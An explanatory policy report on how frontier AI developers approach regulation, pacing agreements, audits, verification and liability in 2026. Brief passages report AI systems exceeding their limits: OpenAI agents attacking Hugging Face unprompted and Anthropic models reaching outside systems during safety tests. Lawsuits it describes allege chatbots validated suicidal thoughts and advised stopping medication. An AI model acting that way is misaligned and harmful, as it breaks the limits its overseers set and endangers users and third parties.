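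Illinois followed California and New York with a frontier safety law, SB 315. Two California bills concern who would check developers' work. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let approved private bodies certify models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors. Neither proposal would limit what a company may train or release.

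In Congress, the main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It came out of a larger draft that, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The act would pre-empt new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says it would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

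The act's duties increase with a company's size. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for yearly audits. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The government could restrict a model only in an emergency, when the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

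OpenAI's lobbyists were backing regulatory provisions in the act by September. On 9 September the company also publicly called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). This is consistent with its 2024 argument against SB 1047 that regulation should be federal.

Anthropic sent members of Congress its own draft bill, which would have required testing, published safety plans and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators, who would have had 72 hours to report an imminent risk. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could have stopped a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.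 Only the Commerce Department could have suspended a model, and it would first have had to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

The November elections changed the prospects of all these proposals by giving Democrats both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version of the FRONTIER Act, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version also adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

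### Calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatures at first and later more than 1,300. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The letter mainly asked Washington to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The letter did not ask for a slowdown. Its signatories said that competitive pressure prevented any one company from slowing alone.

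Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a mechanism for countries to coordinate a pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

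Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and gave two reasons. AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps:

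1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuous access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, China above all.

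Anthropic committed only to the first step, an audit. Restraint begins with the second step, which a company cannot take alone. Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Rivals differed in how far they agreed with Dario Amodei. Altman wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (*Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express) and promised to admit evaluators on similar terms. Musk posted "Dario is right" and added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public (*Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Outlook India). This suggests he accepted a limit on release but doubted one on training. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down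 together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, ETV Bharat, 2026).

Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to keep American dominance. The third step had lost its two most important participants for the time being, though Washington and Beijing agreed that month on a hotline for AI incidents.

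On 30 November Amodei published a sequel that outlined legislation in five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and safety thresholds that developers must meet before they advance further. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a better one. The government could block a model that failed its safety tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) calls the outline more detailed than anything OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI has proposed.

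Anthropic took some steps at once. It will wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model work on its successors, except for safety research. It has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. It had released two such models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control").

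How much a wait slows a company depends on how often it trains a new model. If it trains one every 180 days, a 14-day wait still lets the newest model work on its successor for 166 days (92% of the time), and a 90-day wait lets it do so for half the time. The previous model can keep working during the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that dangerous AI is six model generations away once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, which he regards as hopelessly little.

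Anthropic can also drop these measures at any time, as it did in February with an earlier promise to pause, so they are not yet restraint in the strict sense.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump. They agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge. It also sets no standard for what an auditor must test. Trump described the arrangement as self-policing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

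The companies met officials on 3 December and accepted some deadlines. They will set up the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, and put minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company chooses its own auditor, and nobody can stop a model if the auditor finds a problem. The accord resembles Responsible Care before the chemical industry required outside audits, except that the AI companies will have outside auditors.

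### The record by company

All five developers in the table signed the accord, so it leaves the accord out.

| Company | Duties to disclose or undergo audits | Restraint on training or release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sought an easier route to compliance with SB 53. Backed parts of the FRONTIER Act and promised to admit evaluators in 2026 | Asked for licensing in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024, backed pacing in 2026 | Asked for pre-emption in 2025 |
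| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53. Committed to evaluators and drafted a federal bill in 2026 | Gave SB 1047 qualified support. Asked for a legal waiting period in 2026 | Opposed the ten-year ban in 2025. Its own draft bill would override some |
| Google | No separate commitment on evaluators | Opposed SB 1047. Hassabis backed pacing in 2026 | Lobbied for the ten-year ban |
| Meta | Welcomed SB 53 once it was law | Opposed SB 1047. Zuckerberg saw no need for a joint slowdown | Lobbied for the ten-year ban |
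| xAI | Sued over California's training-data law | Musk backed SB 1047 and Amodei's first essay | Sued over Colorado's AI law |

Every company in the table accepts some disclosure or auditing, though xAI has also fought it in court. Support for restraint is newer and consists mostly of statements by chief executives. Three of the five companies opposed SB 1047, the only bill here that would have forbidden a company to release a dangerous model in ordinary circumstances.

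### Do the positions match the companies' interests?

Frontier AI developers' positions on state laws mostly match their financial interests. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all asked for a single national rule, which would cost them less than following separate state laws. The exception is Anthropic, which in 2025 opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws even though the ban would have saved it money too.

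A company's position in the race affects its view of restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed to slow everyone down. A limit hurts a leader less than it hurts a company that needs to catch up. Zuckerberg's answer fits this logic, since Meta is behind and would have to stay there. Musk is also behind, yet he backed the essay. His remark about research helps explain this, because a company that only withholds products can keep catching up in its research.

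Other parts of Anthropic's programme also serve its interests. Amodei asks Congress for three bills that would tighten controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back competitors and cost Anthropic little. He also wants a crackdown on the large-scale copying of models' outputs to train rival systems. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, recorded that Anthropic did not join other companies in signing a July letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic says it has never sought a ban on such models, but its business depends on selling access to models that others cannot download.

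Two of its positions are harder to explain by self-interest. The first is on liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei opposing any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause and saying that obeying an AI law should not protect a developer from lawsuits. In 1997, cigarette companies asked for nearly the opposite. The second is the delay in training. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". The leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

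Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the second essay. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had already fallen below their issue price once, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the speed limit. Still, the rise makes it unlikely that they expected the limit to cause heavy losses.

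### Are the positions the same everywhere?

Anthropic's two autumn proposals are the clearest test case. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, agrees with much of the November essay, but he says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an October industry draft that did none of what the essay describes. This draft appears to be the bill Baker Botts summarised.

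| | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's outline, 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Testing, safety plans, registered outside evaluators | Testing, risk assessments, evaluators inside the company |
| Stopping a model | Commerce Department may ask a judge, for near-term catastrophic risks only | Government may block models that it finds unsafe |
| Speed of development | No limit, by Bullock's account | 60–90 day wait before a new model helps to build the next |
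| State laws | Overrides some | States free to go further in most areas |

Bullock's claim about audits is too sweeping, because the draft did include them. The contrast is real on restraint and pre-emption. He reports that people at Anthropic say they now regard the bill as a mistake, but he doesn't believe them.

Between the draft and the essay, Democrats won Congress and Trahan changed her bill so that stronger state laws would survive. The company may have been adjusting to the new majority, in which case its support is strategic and might change back. But Amodei had argued against wiping out state laws in June 2025, when Republicans controlled Congress and the idea was popular with the White House, so his view of pre-emption looks steadier than his lobbyists' draft suggests.

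OpenAI's position has changed more. It supported licensing in 2023, called prior approval disastrous in 2025, and supported pacing in 2026. It has consistently preferred federal regulation to state regulation. In March 2023, the same month he incorporated xAI, Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

Lobbying disclosures don't show which side a company took, so trade associations are more informative. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law this year. Its president, Matt Schruers, told a panel on 1 December that the aim was a "harmonized national approach" and not pre-emption for its own sake, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would have created a national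 approach, but the association was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of it. Google researchers signed a letter about slowing down, and Hassabis spoke in support of Amodei's essay, while the association that represents Google in Washington focused on removing state rules.

Election spending divides the companies in much the same way. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is among the main backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million and wants a single, light national standard. Meta has paid for its own political funds. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

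### Favourable rules or honest warnings

Many critics think the companies want to write the rules that will govern them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that rules aimed at developers with many lawyers let those developers draft the terms and shut out newcomers. This objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, because its heaviest duties apply only above $5 billion of revenue. The newsletter Amuse on X accepts this but warns that if only a few firms qualify as verifiers and each review takes months, a growing company could run out of money while it waits.

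Safety researchers make almost the opposite complaint. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect case-by-case approval to officially sanction dangerous work, because nobody can yet reliably tell which models are safe. The two criticisms are compatible, since a rule can be expensive enough to deter small companies and still too weak to change what large ones do.

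There is also good reason to think the warnings are sincere. More than a thousand employees signed the July letter, and most of them have nothing to do with lobbying. They usually own shares, and OpenAI contributed to the text, but an employer does not normally want its chief scientist to sign a statement that its industry may need to slow down. Amodei's explanation for his change of mind is at least coherent. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but by 2026 models could attack other companies' computers. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

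Executives' support for restraint may not last even if they believe what they say. Amodei may be wholly honest about the danger and still run a company that would make more money without a speed limit. In that case the limit depends on his conviction and on shareholders' willingness to tolerate it. Karpf allows that the concern may be genuine but still thinks it a poor reason to let the industry police itself.

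The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is stricter than the companies' own proposals. It would pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules and permanently ban systems that surpass human intellect. In his second essay, Amodei calls pausing "infeasible and undesirable", so Anthropic's support stops well short of the bill.

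Bullock proposes a fairer test: write the essay's five principles into a strong federal bill and ask Anthropic whether it supports the text. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of those principles as possible one of his top priorities. Trahan's rewritten bill will not provide that test, because its new terms on self-improvement require disclosure and audits but not the 60-day wait. No sponsor has yet put that wait into a bill.

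## Substitutes and market advantage: do they exist for AI developers?

DuPont accepted limits on CFCs once it expected to sell something more profitable in their place, and Xcel Energy came to favour a renewable power rule that cost its competitors more than it cost Xcel. Each company could expect to earn more with the rule than without it. AI developers can't expect the same from a limit on training. Audits and licences come closer to offering that advantage, because they could burden some competitors more than others.

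### What could replace a frontier model

A substitute would give a developer a reason to stop opposing restraint only if it could do a frontier model's job and, like DuPont's replacement chemicals, earn more once a rule limited the original.

| Candidate | Does it exist? | Would customers pay more for it? | Does it need a rule to sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower, weaker or less autonomous models | Yes | No, they pay much less | No |
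| Scientist AI | In theory, with core parts still to be tested at scale | Unknown, no commercial sales yet | Probably, as a compulsory check on other models |
| Frontier models with proven safety | No accepted proof yet | Perhaps for reliability, hardly for preventing catastrophes | Yes, for preventing catastrophes |

A model that answers questions but cannot act on a computer by itself is less dangerous than an autonomous agent. A model a generation or two behind the best is usually less dangerous too. Many companies sell such models, but the price keeps falling. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an estimate by the investment research company Morningstar that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance has dropped by 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents.

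Customers pay for the newest models instead. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. On Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open-weight models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Its share of the text must have been under half, so its customers paid roughly twice as much or more per unit of text as everyone else on the platform.

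A rule against highly autonomous models would push these customers towards weaker ones. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain nothing from the switch, because many companies can supply weaker models, some for free, whereas few could make DuPont's substitutes.

Anthropic voluntarily restricts who can buy one of its products. It offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted for cybersecurity or biomedical work, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). But Mythos is still a frontier model, so it is not a substitute for the product that a training limit would restrict.

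The most developed proposal for a different kind of AI comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, and LawZero, the non-profit in Montreal where he is scientific director. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would predict and explain but have no goals of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how it would work. Software would first convert the training text into statements that separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The system would then learn to estimate how probable a statement is, given all the evidence. Its training would never reward it for what happens after people act on its answers, which is meant to leave it no reason to flatter or manipulate them. Separate code would decide whether to release each answer,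 using the system's own estimate of the harm:

*withhold the answer if (log-odds of harm if released) − (log-odds of harm if withheld) > α*

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and α is a safety threshold. Suppose the system estimates the chance of some harm at 1 in 10,000 if it stays silent and 1 in 1,000 if it answers. The log-odds differ by 2.3, so it would withhold the answer if α were 2.

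Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training would be very unlikely to produce a system that could cause serious harm despite this check. Such a system would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training would push it to do so. The proof does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of an agent built around the predictor. The researchers list requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but do not give a finished algorithm. In July, LawZero (2026) said that computing resources donated by the chipmaker Nvidia would be essential for training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale.

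According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), accuracy and safety reinforce each other. If that held in practice, LawZero's Scientist AI could win customers without any rule. But nobody has shown that it could do the work companies now buy agents to do. So far, governments and donors are paying for it. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. That is less than half a percent of what Anthropic alone must pay in the year to September 2027 under its computing contracts and other commitments.

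LawZero also expects the system to serve as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' models, which would supplement a frontier model without replacing it. A law requiring an independent check on AI agents might create a market for one, but the sales would go to LawZero or another supplier, whereas DuPont expected to make the new sales itself.

Developers could instead sell frontier models on proven safety, and Anthropic comes closest to doing so. More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought it at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). These companies may trust its approach to safety or simply prefer its models. Events in the third quarter point towards the second explanation. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45%, and in September it cut the price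 of Claude Opus by 20%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to users' dislike of several Claude models and to a strong rival from OpenAI.

Nobody can yet offer the proof either. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had reached outside computer systems during safety tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that a testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet.

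Customers also have little reason to pay for some kinds of safety. A business will pay more for a model that does not delete its files, because the business would suffer the loss. If a model helps a stranger design a weapon, the harm falls mostly on people who are not customers. Appliance makers that bought CFCs likewise had little reason to pay more for substitutes, because the harm fell mostly on others. A rule could make every buyer pay for protection against catastrophes, but regulators would need a test that distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones.

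### How much each company depends on frontier models

CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue. Anthropic states in its prospectus that "substantially all of our revenue" comes from its AI tools, and OpenAI also sells little else. In 2024, advertising supplied about three-quarters of revenue at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and nearly all of it at Meta. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which also launches rockets.

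Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Its revenue for all of 2023 was $41 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The 2026 figure comes from a stock market filing, but part-year results are normally unaudited. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027 and publishes no such accounts, so this autumn's press reports of its revenue have relied on unnamed sources.

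Anthropic's long-term contracts make a limit more costly for it. By November it had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, almost all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.9 billion (the nine-month total minus $16.3 billion for the first half), or $67.6 billion a year at that pace. Anthropic therefore needs more growth or investors' money to cover these bills, even before it pays its staff. It had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could get through some slow quarters. It could also use computing power freed by a training limit to serve customers, if they still wanted the older models.

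Having other businesses has not made companies more willing to accept restraint. Anthropic, which depends almost completely on frontier models, has gone further in supporting limits than Google or Meta. A company with other income loses less by giving in, but it still needs a reason to. DuPont resisted limits for twelve years on a product it could easily have done without.

The diversified companies also have more at stake than sales of their own models. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all have large contracts to supply Anthropic, and some of its suppliers also own its shares. A limit on Anthropic's training could reduce what these companies earn from renting out chips and servers.

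Anthropic's seven founders can resist shareholders more easily than most managers, because they jointly own one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. They could accept an expensive limit that other shareholders opposed. But they would still need investors and lenders to help finance the contracts, and those investors could refuse.

### Which rules would favour the largest developers

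Audits and safety evaluations are mostly fixed costs, so they take up a smaller share of revenue at larger companies. If they cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.1% of its revenue on them, based on its average 2026 pace of about $44 billion a year. A company with revenue of $500 million would spend 10%.

Legislators have removed much of this advantage by exempting small companies. SB 315 in Illinois applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and Anthropic would have been far below that in 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, likewise recommends that regulators try to spare smaller developers "unnecessary compliance burden".

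The exemptions leave the large developers bound by the same rules, probably at similar cost. Suppose a law binds five large developers and no one else sells in their market. By Kennard's formula, one of them gains only if the other four pay, on average, at least 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 times as much as it does to comply. If five developers outside the law also sell there, the figure rises to 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. An advantage of that size is unlikely among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which can all afford the same auditors.

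Requiring a licence to release a model could create a much larger advantage, because open-weight developers might find one nearly impossible to obtain. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor users, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses this control over every downloaded copy. If a licence required such control, an open-weight developer could not meet the terms for its strongest models, however much it spent.

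Closed developers would gain from keeping open-weight models out of the market. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the best open models are on average about four months behind closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the differences between advanced models may narrow. Closed developers therefore have a commercial reason to favour licensing, whatever their other reasons. But an American licensing requirement would not bind Moonshot in China, so the advantage would depend on also stopping American companies from using its models.

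A cap on training would affect the leaders first, because a company four months behind may not reach the limit until later. If Amodei's proposed waiting period stopped all progress by the leading developers for 90 days while open-weight developers continued at their usual pace, the gap would shrink from four months to about one. A second such pause would put the open-weight developers ahead. This is an extreme case, because Amodei would let older models keep working on their successors during the wait.

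Open-weight developers might also slow, since they learn partly from the leaders' models. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other AI companies that trained their systems on Claude's answers. That is $1.7–2.3 billion of the nine-month total. But copying answers is only one source of open-weight developers' progress, and nobody has published an estimate of how much they would slow without newer models to copy.

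If a cap bound every developer equally, the leaders could keep their lead and replace their models less often. Without assurance that it would, they would be giving competitors time to catch up. DuPont made a similar calculation in 1987, when it supported the ozone treaty on condition that European producers gain no advantage from it.

### Anthropic's conditional promise to pause

Anthropic originally committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, whatever its rivals did, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of its safety policy, in force from 24 February 2026, made any delay depend on competitors.

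The new commitments cover "highly capable" models, those that could fully automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now, Anthropic will apply the term to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. An appendix sets out what the company will do in different situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
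| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed to contain catastrophic risk, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can contain catastrophic risk | To delay until it matches or exceeds their safety |
| A competitor is close behind and its safety is weak or unknown | No specific promise to delay |

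The third row follows from what the appendix leaves out. Elsewhere, the policy says that if Anthropic proceeds largely because other developers pose similar risks, it must publish its reasoning about them and obtain explicit approval from its board and the trust that oversees it. This requires the company to explain its decision but does not prevent it from going ahead.

Anthropic gives a safety reason for the change, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, adds that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because admitting it could trigger a costly pause.

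Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer promise. A critic on LessWrong replied that the earlier text had read as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. The critic is more convincing on how people would understand the policy, even if Karnofsky is right about what it formally allowed.

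The February text can still cause delays, but only when Anthropic is clearly ahead or its rivals are demonstrably safe. Anthropic will seldom have the evidence to establish either, because several developers are close together and none can inspect the others. The policy itself states that Anthropic will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the appendix.

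In its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a new base model for more than a month to protect it better against theft, and warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will otherwise slow down only with the rest of the industry. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted a month later is a small exception.

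### What verification would have to deliver

A cap that binds everyone can be profitable, but each company then has a reason to break it secretly. The two-company market used earlier to illustrate a limit on output shows how much trust a company would need. There each company earned 11.1 without a cap and 12.5 if both kept to it. If one of them secretly produces as much as suits it, it earns 14.1 and the company that obeys earns 9.4. A company that intends to obey should join only if

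*c ≤ (12.5 − 11.1) ÷ (12.5 − 9.4)*

where c is the chance that its rival cheats. The limit is a little under 45%.

AI companies could lose far more than this. A rival that secretly trained a much better model might take most of their customers. If it took all of them, the 9.4 would become zero and the limit would fall to 11%, so a shared cap would be profitable only if verification kept the chance of cheating below that. Even perfect verification would not make the cap worth joining if it did not raise profits. Its effect on profits is uncertain because developers would spend less on replacing their models but might also sell less. Anthropic says each new version of Claude has increased its sales.

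Inspectors would also have to detect cheating quickly. If a competitor is four months behind and cheating takes six months to discover, the leader may lose its position before anyone finds out. Inspectors would need access to developers' internal records too. They could check compliance with a CFC limit by counting the tonnes that factories produced, but Amodei's waiting period would restrict what a company does inside its own laboratories with a model it may not have released. Embedded evaluators could check compliance at American companies that let them in.

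An international agreement would need equivalent access to Chinese laboratories and a penalty for staying outside. The Montreal Protocol barred its members from importing CFCs from countries that had not joined. Governments could deny chips or customers to AI developers that refused to take part, but they could not recall open-weight models already released. Anyone with enough computing power could develop those models further, so inspectors would have to monitor large data centres as well as known AI companies.

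The talks between Washington and Beijing have not gone nearly that far. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official statements from both governments, which agreed in September to exchange views on AI's benefits and risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Before the next round, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share the best ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the incident channel. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* also reports his warning that neither side should have illusions about their differences. Shared testing methods could eventually help inspectors agree on what counts as a dangerous model. But none of the announced aims would limit training or let either country check the other's laboratories, so an American developer still could not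 know whether its Chinese competitors were slowing down too.

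## Liability, regulatory threat and reputation: do they press on AI developers?

AI developers have no safer product that would earn them more, and they cannot yet check whether a competitor is obeying a shared limit. If they accept restraint in the next few years, it will probably be because of outside pressure. Courts, governments and the public are all putting more pressure on them than a year ago, but mostly over issues other than how fast they train stronger models.

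### Lawsuits over chatbots

In 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists some of the suits that followed. One concerns a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and then himself. The widow of a man killed in a mass shooting at Florida State University brought another. The accused gunman had talked to ChatGPT. James Gates says that the chatbot helped his wife plan to poison him, although prosecutors dropped their case against her for lack of evidence.

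On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits, including one by the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide in April. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) lists the claims, which include product liability, which treats the chatbot as a defective product, and negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Later that month, the parents of a 31-year-old woman sued, alleging that ChatGPT had advised her to stop taking her epilepsy medication. OpenAI replied that the case involved an older version and that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations.

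In the Raine case, OpenAI denied the allegations and argued that Adam's misuse of the product had at least contributed to the harm. Cigarette companies won for decades by arguing similarly that smokers had chosen the risk. That argument should work less well for OpenAI, because a court may doubt that a 16-year-old could accept such a risk, and the people killed in Connecticut and Florida were victims of someone else's use of the chatbot.

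AI companies may also lack a protection that social media companies relied on. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* cites a Moody's report that it may protect AI companies less, because their systems help create the content.

The suits have already coincided with some limits. Character.AI, a smaller chatbot company, barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025, while several families were suing it. OpenAI added parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Besides damages, the Habib family wants children's access to ChatGPT restricted until someone independent has verified that it is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). That would restrain who may use a chatbot, but OpenAI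 could comply and still train its next model.

The states are the plaintiffs to watch, because state attorneys general negotiated the tobacco limits. Eight states have filed separate suits alleging that ChatGPT harmed users, according to a Reuters report cited in Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). More than 30 states had sued the cigarette companies by the time of the June 1997 settlement. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won attorney general offices in five more states in November. Republican states sue AI companies too, and Florida is suing both OpenAI and Sam Altman personally.

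### What the claims cost

A copyright case has cost an AI developer more than any known settlement over a chatbot death. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading their books from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works. A judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work a company wilfully infringes, so Anthropic could in theory have owed more than $70 billion. It promised to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement put no limit on training.

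When Anthropic settled, its annualized revenue was a little over $5 billion, so the settlement equaled about 30% of a year's sales. In the third quarter of 2026 the company took in about $184 million a day, so the same sum would have equaled about eight days of revenue. Legal claims would have to grow as fast as the company's revenue to put the same financial pressure on it.

Investors seem unworried by AI developers' legal risks. Anthropic described its own at length in its prospectus, and investors reportedly ordered six times as many shares as it offered, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. In 1997, by contrast, investors valued RJR's American cigarette business at close to nothing because of lawsuits. AI developers' shareholders have no reason yet to want the kind of bargain that RJR's did.

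### What insurers will not cover

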